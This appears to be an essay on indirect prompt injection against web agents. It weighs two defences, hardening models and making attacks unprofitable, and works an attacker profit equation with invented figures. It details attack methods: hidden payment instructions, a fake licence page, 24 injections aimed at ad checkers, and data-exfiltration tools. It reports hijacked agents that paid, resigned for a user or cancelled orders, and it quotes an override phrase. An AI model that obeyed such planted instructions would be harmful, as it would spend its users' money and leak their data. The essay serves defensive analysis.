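# Fighting the hijacking of web agents through the attacker's costs and profits

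## How web agents are hijacked, and two ways to fight it

A web agent is an AI system that browses websites and acts on them for a user, for example by buying, booking or sending messages. It is built around a large language model, a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. Other software turns some of the model's output into clicks, keystrokes and requests to other programs. Such agents are now consumer products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views pages, clicks and types in the user's browser. OpenAI's newer "dots" run all the time and can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

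Web agents read text written by strangers, some of it aimed at the agents. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system will read, to make it serve someone other than its user. The agent is hijacked if it carries out those instructions.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. Prompt injection was already known, but researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can reach other people's systems without any access to them, by planting text where those systems are likely to retrieve it. They tested this on Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and on applications they built themselves. In Microsoft's Edge browser, where the chatbot could read the open page from a sidebar, text hidden from the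 user was enough to steer the model. They also noted that this attack takes little skill and little money compared with other attacks on machine learning, which could give attackers an economic incentive to use it. Most later work on defences has left this incentive aside.

### One hijacking from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a desk lamp for under $40 and buy it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes the loop that a typical agent follows, and this task fits it well.

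First the software combines the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions, and the user's request into one input for the model. The model reads this input and produces a tool call, a short text that names a tool and the values to give it, such as "open page" and an address. The software runs the call and adds the result, here the text of a shop's page, to the same input. Then the model reads the whole input again and produces the next call.

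Now suppose the shop's page contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background. Human visitors can't see it, but the model receives it along with the price and the product description. The paragraph says that assistants must first buy a $100 gift card and enter its code in a form on the page. If the model treats this as part of its task, its next two tool calls buy the card and submit the code. The software runs them because they look like any other calls. The loop then continues and the lamp may even arrive, so the user might learn of the gift card only from a bank statement.

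The lamp example is invented, but OpenAI has demonstrated the same sequence on its own product, Atlas. In a test, an automated attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent opened the email, treated its contents as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf instead. The problem has also been found outside companies' tests of their own products. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send files out.

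Injected text has also become harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early versions could be as simple as a line added to a Wikipedia article, while the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through deception. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email written like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring. Among its ordinary action items was a statement that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would find little in this email, because detecting the attack means detecting a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

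### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains the cause by comparing it with an older flaw, SQL injection. Websites use the language SQL to query their databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a web form, and a carelessly written site passes it to the database, which runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves marked slots for values, and the database engine can never interpret the contents of a slot as a command.

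A language model has no such slot. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. In David C's example, a recruiter's system sends a model a request to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The request and the hidden instruction reach the model in the same form, and nothing in how the model works gives the request authority over the instruction.

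Developers try to mark the difference by putting labels around outside text, or by training models to give priority to the developer's and user's instructions. Wang and colleagues explain that labels fall short because the model still processes everything as one sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text. They describe the parts of the input as competing for attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs them against one another. Successful injections draw weight away from the system prompt and towards themselves.

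Many useful tasks require an agent to act on what it finds on a page, so it cannot simply ignore every instruction there. It may have to follow a configuration file, or choose between two actions depending on what a page contains. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks, and they found that most existing benchmarks leave them out. When a benchmark's user requests already specify everything, a defence can discard all outside text and lose nothing, so it looks better than it would in use.

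David C's argument is about guarantees, however, and does not settle how often injections succeed. Human office workers have no parameterised slot either, yet most would not resign because an email told them to. A model could in principle become very good at judging which instructions to follow without having a boundary that makes mistakes impossible. How far training can improve that judgement has to be measured.

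### Hardening the model

Model hardening is training or filtering that makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for training that improves Gemini's own ability to detect and ignore such instructions. Gavish reports that Google's staff, automated tools and paid outside researchers look for attacks that work. Google's security teams reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue. A system then generates variants of the catalogued attacks, and engineers use some variants to retrain the defences and keep others for testing.

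The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) calculates it this way, as an average over all attempts in test environments that the attacking model did not train on. It also reports the share of scenarios in which an attacker found an attack that worked, which is different from the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Even an injection that works only once in a thousand times will still hijack about 50 agents if 50,000 load the page.

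The rate also depends on who is attacking. In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises the attack against the particular defence it must beat. OpenAI built its Atlas attacker to work this way. The attacking model drafts an injection, sends it to a simulator, receives a full trace of how the target agent would reason and act, and rewrites the draft before committing to a final version. OpenAI went further with GPT-Red, the attacking model it described in July 2026, by training it alongside a group of defending models. It rewarded the attacker for each valid failure and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their original tasks, so each side had to improve as the other did.

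In one trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It refined its attacks on a simulated copy of the machine's agent before using them on the real one. It got the agent to cut an expensive item to the minimum price of 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. A test with a fixed list of old attacks would not have revealed these weaknesses. Yet Wang and colleagues found that evaluations of defences still rely mainly on hand-written templates, although 14 of the 37 attack papers in their survey use automated search. A defence that stops most template attacks may still fail against an attacker with time to experiment.

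OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the gains were large. By August the company was reporting a failure rate of about 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes higher rates for attacks that came through tools and outside content, which is how attacks reach a web agent.

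### Whether anyone expects a complete fix

Google, OpenAI and the NCSC do not promise that prompt injection will go away. Google's Gavish wrote in April 2026 that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." OpenAI was most direct in December 2025, when it called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering. Its later publications are more hopeful about how well models can resist it. In March 2026 the company expected that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human agent, but said this would not always be feasible or worth the cost. The GPT-Red results in July were also encouraging, but OpenAI presented them as a reason to keep training, alongside other safeguards and live monitoring, and did not withdraw its earlier judgement.

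The NCSC is the most sceptical of the three. David C wrote that injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, and warned buyers to distrust products that claim to stop it. In May 2026 the NCSC joined agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies take no position on whether a complete fix is possible, but they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which suggests they have little confidence that one will come soon. An agent with a payment card and access to its user's email hardly fits that description. A month later, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that ranks software vulnerabilities, also called injection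 an "unresolved problem".

The companies' admissions deserve some weight, because both sell these products and would gain from announcing a cure. The July results suggest that success rates need not stay high, but they don't affect the NCSC's point about guarantees. If some injections will always get through, it matters a lot what an attacker gains from each one.

### Making the attack unprofitable

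The second strategy treats the attacker as a business and tries to make it lose money in three ways. One is to make reaching agents and testing injections against them more expensive, slower or riskier. Another is to cut off the steps by which a hijacked agent yields something the attacker can spend or use. The last is to block the payments on which the attack depends.

In the lamp example, the attacker needs more than a model that follows the hidden instructions. The shop must sell the gift card, the code must still be valid when it reaches the attacker, and someone must be willing to buy the code or the goods it pays for. If the card's issuer delayed activation by a day and cancelled suspicious orders during that time, the attacker would earn nothing even if the model did everything the hidden paragraph told it to do.

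The two strategies overlap because hardening a model also raises the attacker's costs, for example when an attack takes a thousand attempts instead of ten. OpenAI says its hardening work is meant to "raise the cost of exploitation". But hardening works only through the model, while the economic strategy also enlists banks, card networks, shops and websites, none of which has to understand how a language model processes a page. Defenders have tried similar measures against spam, payment fraud and ransomware, and researchers have studied the results. The question is which hijackings this approach can control, and which it leaves to model hardening and restrictions on the agent itself.

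Those restrictions are easy to confuse with economic measures, because both are designed with the expectation that some injections will succeed. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so a separate system caps the refund. Similar restrictions on web agents include asking the user to confirm a purchase and keeping the agent logged out of accounts it does not need. ChatGPT checks whether information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and if so, either shows the information to the user for approval or blocks the transfer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users set for themselves and a separate check before a dot acts.

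Limits on the agent reduce the loss whatever the attacker's motive. Measures against the attacker's income leave the agent as powerful as before and work only against attackers who want money. An attacker who makes an agent send a resignation email, for example, may want revenge or amusement and earns nothing from it. Closing a merchant account or freezing a bank transfer would not prevent this, but requiring confirmation before the agent sends the email would give the user a chance to stop it. Some measures, such as a $50 spending cap, both protect the user and reduce how much an attacker can take from each hijacked agent.

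Limits also make an agent slower or less useful to its user. David C relays a simple rule from an online discussion, that a model reading someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would let an agent reading a stranger's shop page do only what the stranger may do. The stranger may not spend the user's money, so the agent could not buy the lamp. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that those restricting an agent's actions could enforce strict boundaries, but often needed up to three times the normal computation or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks. None of the eight was at once trustworthy, useful and fast. A measure that targets the attacker's finances instead would spare the agent these problems, provided that the attacker has income to lose.

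## What injections found on live websites try to earn

Most of the injections that researchers have found on public websites are jokes, protests, or attempts by site owners to keep AI systems away. A small minority try to make money, using several methods, some of which don't involve the victim's bank account.

### What researchers find when they search the web

Most counts of injections use Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages every month. Google searched several of the archive's snapshots, each holding 2–3 billion pages, and published the results in April 2026. A simple search for phrases such as "if you are an AI" mostly turns up articles about prompt injection, so Google picked out candidate pages with a pattern search, used Gemini to check whether the suspicious text belonged in the surrounding document, and then had people review what was left.

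Much of what Google found was harmless. Pranksters hid instructions for assistants to change their tone. Other authors wanted assistants to add context to summaries of their pages or recommend their business over its rivals. Some tried to drive AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that streams text endlessly. Google used the word "malicious" only for attempts to steal data or destroy files. It saw few attempts at theft, and the example it gave was a site owner's experiment. The destructive injections included commands to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work.

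Google's detections of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Its list of injection categories has none for payments.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) counted injections on live websites in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, and added pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They checked the 31,206 matches and confirmed that 15,387 were real instructions to AI systems. In the Common Crawl data, the confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Site operators had written four-fifths of these. Job adverts, marketplace listings and similar contributions made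 up most of the rest. Visitors' comments made up less than 2%, so attackers rarely planted instructions under someone else's article.

More than half of the 15,387 injections were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually with a demand for nonsense. The most common wording is a request for random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text from reuse, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example with an instruction that any AI filling in a form include a particular word. Another 1,521 promoted products, websites or people, and 13 were attempts to extract secrets. Some injections fall into more than one category. Khodayari and colleagues derived the categories from the injections, and none concerns payments.

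Many of the injections were also old. Where the Internet Archive had a copy of the page from a year earlier, about two-thirds of the copies already contained an injection. Those copies dated from late 2024, when few agents could buy anything. One hint of commercial motives is that injection rates were higher on job-listing, web-hosting and shopping sites than on banking and air travel sites.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the injections. They gave 13 models 100 of the pages with injections, each in four formats, and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. Small open models followed the injection in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which removes the markup showing where the author hid something. Closed-source models, such as GPT, followed it in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%) across all formats. Models followed injections least often on raw pages,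 but in about a quarter of those runs the page was too long for the model to produce a usable summary.

These rates are a poor measure of the danger to a shopper's agent. The models had no tools to act with, and a model that refuses to fill a summary with random numbers might still make a payment that looks like part of its task.

A newer search, reported in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), found even less. Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for AI agents, searched headers, the lines of information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display. Khodayari and colleagues had found half of their injections there. Among 217 million responses from September 2026, the search found 7,959 sites with headers addressed to AI systems, nearly all of them pointers to other files. Thirty sites attempted an injection, 22 of them as pranks. Signals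 Corps also read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites, which give AI systems information about a site, and found two injection attempts. If criminals had taken up injection in large numbers since the spring, they were not using headers or llms.txt files to do it.

Andrews also tested the headers on Claude models in a coding tool. The models ignored the injected instructions by default, but obeyed them in 7 of 9 runs when the user's request told them to follow the site's directions. Users may need to make such a request for context-dependent tasks, such as installing something according to its documentation.

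### What these searches miss

All three searches begin with known phrases or keywords, so they are more likely to find crude injections. An attacker who presents a payment as a normal step in installing software doesn't need to write "ignore previous instructions". The injections most likely to make money may therefore be the hardest for these searches to find. Khodayari and colleagues call their total a lower bound and note that they could also have missed injections in other languages or inside images.

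A site can also show its injection only to AI agents and serve a page without it to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, so some servers already make the distinction this requires.

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, so it misses most social media and all private email. Google said it would study social media separately. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, studied Moltbook, a network where AI agents post to each other. Keane classed 10% of 137,014 items as injections and linked the higher rate in an earlier sample to a single account. Moltbook is a poor guide to the sites where people send agents to shop, and one busy account can evidently distort its figures.

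Hiring is a better example of what happens when the writer of an injection has something to gain. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes a study of 200,000 real résumés from a hiring platform. At least 1% contained hidden instructions to the software that filters applicants, more than a thousand times the share of web pages with injections in Khodayari and colleagues' data. Résumés differ from web pages, and the two teams used different methods, but a gap this large suggests that people write injections where they expect both an AI reader and a reward. Few website owners in October 2025 could be confident that an agent with a payment card would visit their site.

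### Injections that ask for a payment

Most reports of injections meant to make money come from security companies, which sell protection against such attacks and so have a reason to make them look serious.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the most carefully built injection. An attacker set up a documentation page for a fake Python package and filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly. An agent helping a developer with the package finds the page and reads that a missing licence key is causing an error, which a $3 developer licence will fix. The attacker put this message both in the structured data that search engines use to interpret the page and in text positioned off the edge of the screen. The agent can pay by card through a link to the payment company Stripe, or send about 0.0012 ETH (the cryptocurrency ether) to the attacker's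 wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displays a fake key so that the purchase seems to have worked.

Each step looks like an ordinary purchase. The attacker steals no password, and $3 is so little that the user may never query it.

Zscaler tested the page on its own agent, running it with 26 different models. The agent could browse and pay, had no spending limit, and had instructions to operate independently. Four models paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are now older models. Zscaler also does not give the number of attempts per model, so the result is a share of models rather than an attack success rate.

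*Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, describes a much cruder attempt, in which a hidden comment in a page's code gave a PayPal link and instructions to send $5,000 and confirm. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani argues that the exact amount, link and steps show this was a real attack and not a test. That seems too confident. A prankster could write the same comment in a minute, and a user is far more likely to notice a missing $5,000 than a missing $3.

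Unit 42 also found pages meant to make an agent subscribe to a paid plan, donate through Stripe, or buy running shoes for $45. The shoe page contains a hidden warning that the agent will fail a test unless it buys the shoes immediately.

The companies' reports overlap, so there are fewer separate cases than there seem to be. Unit 42 and Sewani found the $5,000 request on the same website. Zscaler also links ten sites, including the shoe site and the fake licence page, to a single GitHub account, so one operator may be behind the most convincing attempts to make agents pay.

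It is also unclear how organised these injections are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that Google and Forcepoint published their findings in the same week, but the two companies interpreted similar material very differently. Google saw mostly individual site owners running experiments or pranks. Forcepoint's Sewani saw signs of organised tooling, because several sites used the same wording. But Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates covered 95% of the injections they found, and many of these are nonsense requests. People copy jokes too, so shared wording is weak evidence of a criminal toolkit.

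### Injections that pay off through people or data

Some injections are meant to make an AI system help defraud people. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a page that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented comments. Its code contained 24 injections aimed at automated systems that check adverts for scams, with instructions to approve this one. The attacker hid them in different ways, including zero-size text, several languages, and encoded strings that a script decodes after the page loads. A filter would have to catch every one. If the advert gets through, the money comes from people who see it and buy the glasses, not from an agent. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker.

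Zscaler's second case also needs a human victim. A site imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contains hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it as the first and most authoritative source. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler also gave them the real one. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and another did when it appeared alone.

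Ordinary companies use similar methods to advertise. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. When a user clicks one, it passes the assistant a prompt instructing it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. A company that gains customers this way earns money through normal sales, so a bank would see nothing unusual.

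Other site owners want visitors. Sewani describes a page with hidden instructions to send users to a particular website, and calls this one of the most widely used patterns. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 instances of a template with the same instruction and the same closing words, "Stop here", all on a single host.

Data theft is rare on public pages. One of Sewani's ten cases is a request for an AI assistant's secret API key, a kind of password for programs, which a thief could use or sell. The same text includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag". In hacking competitions, a flag is the hidden string that players try to find, so this page may belong to a game.

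Criminals who sell injection tools seem more interested in data. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Prices start at about $150 a month. In Proofpoint's examples, the hidden text contains instructions for an assistant to upload financial files, send every spreadsheet to an email address, or steal passwords from files on the user's computer. The calendar version needs no action from the victim, because the invitation enters the calendar automatically and an assistant may then summarise it.

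Proofpoint calls these tools experimental, and an advertised price shows only what the seller hopes to get. Three of the four work through inboxes and calendars, which a search of Common Crawl cannot reach. Such a search would also miss invoice fraud aimed at email agents. So finding almost no data theft on public pages is weak evidence that nobody is attempting it.

### Four routes to profit

The cases above show four ways to turn a hijacked agent into something the attacker can spend or use. They differ in where the money comes from.

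| Route to profit | Cases | What must still happen before the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the attacker | Zscaler's $3 licence key; the $5,000 PayPal request and $45 shoes that Unit 42 found | The payment must go through, and the attacker must withdraw the money before anyone reverses it or freezes the account |
| The agent hands over data or credentials | The API key request that Sewani describes; the file and password theft that Proofpoint saw in advertised tools | The attacker must find a buyer, or use the data to commit another crime |
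| An AI system helps a fraud reach people | The glasses advert that Unit 42 found; the fake DeBank site that Zscaler found | A person must believe the advert or recommendation and then pay or give something away |
| An AI system favours the author | The promotional buttons that Microsoft found; the résumés in the Duke University study | A customer must buy, or an employer must hire |

Only the first route requires the agent to pay. Fraud against people also usually ends in a payment, which a bank or card network might stop, but a person makes that payment, and the agent may have no access to money. Promotion and job applications produce income that looks legitimate.

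The table leaves out pranks, vandalism and attempts to keep AI systems away from a site because they earn nothing. A ranking by profit therefore differs from the usual ranking by harm. Unit 42 ranks injections by the damage they could do if they succeeded, so it puts an order to delete a database above a fraudulent payment. That order makes sense for the database's owner, but a vandal has no income to cut off. In Unit 42's data, the most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%) and destruction of data (14.2%), followed by evasion of content review (9.5%), which can lead to money.

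### How much anyone has earned

None of these companies or researchers documents a payment from a hijacked agent to an attacker. Zscaler came closest, because anyone can look up the payments that an Ethereum wallet has received. The wallet on the fake licence page had received money, but in larger amounts than the 0.0012 ETH charged on the page, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. A payment of exactly 0.0012 ETH wouldn't prove that an agent had paid, because the page also offers the licence to human developers. Card and PayPal payments are harder to trace, because the records stay with the companies that process them.

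Attackers could have earned money without anyone noticing, especially in sums of $3. But someone who rented a tool for $150 a month to sell $3 licences would need fifty sales a month to cover the rent.

Google and Proofpoint both explain the modest level of activity partly by what attackers stand to gain. Google writes that threat actors "tend to engage based on cost/benefit considerations". Injection used to be exotic and difficult, and hijacked AI systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. Proofpoint speculates that criminals have too little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

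If they are right, attacks could increase even if models become no easier to fool, because a hijacked agent that can shop and send money is worth more than a chatbot that can only talk. Google expects attacks to increase, both for this reason and because attackers can now use AI agents to automate their own work. Neither company gives figures for the costs or the returns.

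## The attacker's profit equation

Whatever an injection campaign costs and earns, the attacker makes money only if this sum comes out above zero:

profit = N(pvq − c) − F

- N is the number of agents that load the page.
- p is the chance that a load ends in the action the attacker wants, such as a payment.
- v is the amount taken each time this happens.
- q is the share of that amount left to the attacker after cash-out, which means turning stolen value into money the attacker can keep. Reversals, frozen accounts and laundering fees all lower it.
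- c is the cost of getting one agent to load the page, for example through search advertising.
- F is the fixed cost, such as the price of a tool, which is the same for one load or a million.

In practice, p is often lower than the attack success rate measured in a laboratory. An agent may obey the injection but have no card to pay with, or its user may refuse to confirm the purchase.

The equation simplifies one from Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2013), which covers attacks on ordinary internet users. Their equation adds up the expected gain from every user, multiplies the total by the chance that a bank or other service provider fails to stop the fraud, and subtracts the cost of reaching everyone. The simpler version uses averages in place of individual users, splits the cost into c and F, and includes laundering fees as well as the bank's checks in q. Multiplying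 the average p by the average v overstates the attacker's income if the agents that are easiest to hijack belong to people with little to spend.

### Break-even

One load brings in pvq on average, which leaves pvq − c after the cost of exposure. The attacker has to recover F from these small margins. Setting profit to zero gives the number of loads this takes:

N = F/(pvq − c)

The attacker can profit only if pvq is greater than c. If pvq is less than c, each page load adds to the loss, so the attacker loses money faster on a more popular page.

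Suppose v = $3, p = 0.15, q = 0.8, c = $0.10 and F = $150. All five values are assumptions. The $3 comes from the fake licence page, the $150 comes from the cheapest tool that Proofpoint saw advertised, and p is loosely based on the share of Zscaler's models that paid (4 of 26), but q and c are guesses. Each load then brings in 0.15 × $3 × 0.8 = $0.36, which leaves $0.26 after subtracting c, so the attacker breaks even at about 577 loads.

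| Change to the example | Revenue per load | Left after c | Loads to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.36 | $0.26 | 577 |
| F doubles to $300 | $0.36 | $0.26 | 1,154 |
| c doubles to $0.20 | $0.36 | $0.16 | 938 |
| p, v or q halves | $0.18 | $0.08 | 1,875 |
| q falls to 0.2 | $0.09 | −$0.01 | Never |
| p falls to 0.01 | $0.024 | −$0.076 | Never |
| p falls to 0.01, q falls to 0.2, v rises to $5,000 | $10.00 | $9.90 | 16 |

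Cutting p to 0.01 or q to 0.2 makes the $3 attack unprofitable at any volume. Yet with both cuts in place, an attacker who asks for $5,000 earns $10 a load and recovers the fixed cost after 16 loads. The threshold is $50, where revenue is exactly 10 cents a load. In this example, a $50 spending cap would therefore keep the attack from ever being profitable, but only because the cuts to p and q had already greatly reduced the revenue per load.

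The "never" in the table depends on c. An attacker who posts an injection where many agents already go may pay almost nothing for each extra load. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of false news fed to AI trading agents, puts the cost of each extra victim at $0, because one post reaches every agent that reads the same feed. If c is zero, cutting p to 0.01 only raises the break-even point to 6,250 loads, and making both cuts raises it to 25,000. The attacker can still struggle to get enough loads to break even. With a success rate of one in a thousand and q = 0.8, the $3 attack earns only $120 from even 50,000 loads, less than the $150 tool costs.

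### How cheaply the attacker can undo each cut

Revenue is the product of p, v and q, so cutting any of them by the same proportion reduces revenue by the same amount. A bank that halves q hurts the attacker as much as an AI company that halves p. The cuts differ in how much the attacker must spend to reverse them.

At 10,000 loads, the original $3 attack earns $2,450. If model hardening cuts p from 0.15 to 0.01, the attacker would pay up to $2,450 for a new wording that restores it. If banks instead cut q from 0.8 to 0.2, the attacker would pay up to the same amount to restore it. Either defence works only if restoring the original value costs the attacker more than $2,450.

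The attacker can restore p by experimenting with text, and can put a wording that works on any number of pages for free. Restoring q requires other people or companies: a payment processor that will open a new account, an exchange that will convert cryptocurrency, or a buyer for stolen gift cards. Their services may also be cheap, but the attacker can't get them just by changing the text.

An attacker can sometimes raise v just by changing the price on the page. But a higher v will probably lower both p and q, because an agent is more likely to ask its user about a $5,000 payment than a $3 one, and a bank is more likely to stop it. In the $5,000 example, the product of p and q could fall by another 99% before a load no longer covered its 10-cent cost. A hard spending limit is more dependable, because the attacker cannot raise v above it.

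Attackers can also raise v by asking each victim for something different. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar equation: profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. They argue that this fixed cost has forced criminals to seek many victims and treat them all alike, since studying each one took human labour. Language models can do some of that work. In a test on half a million Enron emails, a model found over 600 passwords, and over 95% of its findings were correct. An older scanning tool found just over 300, with slightly under 70% correct. Processing the emails cost roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest models and $1.50 with the older tool, so the model was the better choice only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. Carlini and colleagues expected falling prices to make such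 work profitable more often.

### Why many workable attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley, both at Microsoft Research, wanted to explain why most people suffer so little harm online. One survey found that 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked each year below 5%. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, far more people would have been victims.

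They answer that the weakest link matters to an attacker who studies one victim. Someone who attacks millions of people can't afford to look for each person's weakness, and has to pay for every failed attempt. The attack must therefore be profitable on average, however easy some victims are to attack.

They give the example of people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of customers do this, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million customers tried. If the account holds $100 and 100 attackers use the same method, they all get into that account and have to share the money. On average, each attacker earns a ten-thousandth of a cent per customer tried.

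The $3 licence page has a similar weakness, because setting p at 0.15 assumes that every agent that loads the page can pay. If only one in ten can, p is 0.015 and revenue falls to 3.6 cents a load, well below the 10-cent cost of each load. The attacker would need a cheap way to avoid attracting agents that can't pay.

Careless users can benefit when most other people's agents run models that resist injections. An attack may then lose money overall, and criminals will abandon it even though a few agents would have obeyed. This protection lasts only while attackers cannot identify the weak agents before paying to reach them.

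Florêncio and Herley suggest that better fraud detection may be a bank's best investment, because it reduces the income from every method of attack. They point to reports that stolen credentials sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, a sign that the money was hard to extract. The abstract of *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* also describes the attacker's need to find profitable targets and turn access into money as an opportunity for defenders.

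Florêncio and Herley's argument covers only attackers who want money and do not care whose it is. It excludes attacks motivated by revenge or curiosity, and attacks on a chosen person. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separately covers attackers who incur a cost for each victim.

### Profit is not the same as harm

An attack that makes no profit can still cost its victims money. At 577 loads, the seller of the fake licence has just broken even, but users have already lost about $260. If attackers misjudge p, they may run unprofitable campaigns for some time before giving up, and new attackers can repeat the mistake.

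How q falls also matters to victims. The attacker loses just as much when a money launderer raises the fee as when a bank reverses a payment, and both changes discourage the next attack, but only the reversal returns the user's money.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* describes a much larger gap between the attacker's profit and the value of the trades the attack causes. In one scenario, a false report of a chief executive's arrest makes trading agents sell or stay out of the market. In a simulation, one injection caused about $16,000 of trades per agent, a figure that measures the size of the trades, not the victims' loss. The study estimates that the attacker would make about $10 per agent by trading just ahead of them. With a thousand such agents, the attack would cause $16 million of trades and earn the attacker $10,000.

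An attacker can also gain more than the victim loses. Florêncio and Herley note that a criminal who uses a stranger's computer to send spam may earn a lot while the owner loses almost nothing.

### Displacement

Displacement happens when defenders block one method, payment system or victim and attackers move to another. An attacker with other options abandons injection once the same effort would earn more elsewhere, even if injection is still profitable.

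Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with an attack on the system that European bank cards use to check a PIN. Researchers had shown that the attack worked, but criminals had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards without that protection. Criminals may be staying away from web agents for the same reason, if deceiving people directly is still as profitable as Proofpoint suspects.

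An attacker can undo much of a cut in q by switching to another payment system, but how much depends on how many agents can use it. The fake licence page already accepts both cards and cryptocurrency. Suppose that card networks cut q to 0.2 for card payments, while the attacker still keeps 0.7 of each cryptocurrency payment. If every agent can pay either way, the attacker switches to cryptocurrency and breaks even at 698 loads instead of 577. If only a third of the agents can pay in cryptocurrency, p drops to 0.05 and the break-even point rises to 30,000 loads.

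The public benefit of a defence is the harm it prevents minus the harm of whatever the attackers do next. Their second choice presumably pays them less, or they would have chosen it already, but it may do more damage. In a model from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), detection pushes an attacker towards irreversible harms. This result assumes that the attacker has a fixed amount of effort, so effort blocked in one place must go somewhere else. An attacker who can take a job or retire might not behave this way. Nagaraj and Lee also find that removing a dangerous capability from an agent keeps working as attackers improve, while detection has to improve along with them. For instance, if an agent has no means of sending cryptocurrency, the attacker has nothing to switch to.

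Bono (2026) argues in *The Adversarial Discount* that if attackers choose the target with the highest expected payoff, each organisation that protects itself diverts some of them to other organisations. Bono concludes that organisations spend too much on their own protection and too little on sharing what they know about attacks, which would help everyone. This argument informally extends Bono's model and is not proved within it.

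### When attackers respond to better defences

The profit equation treats p and q as fixed, but attackers can spend money to change them. Several 2026 papers study this with Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. The defender usually moves first, for example by choosing how much to spend on testing.

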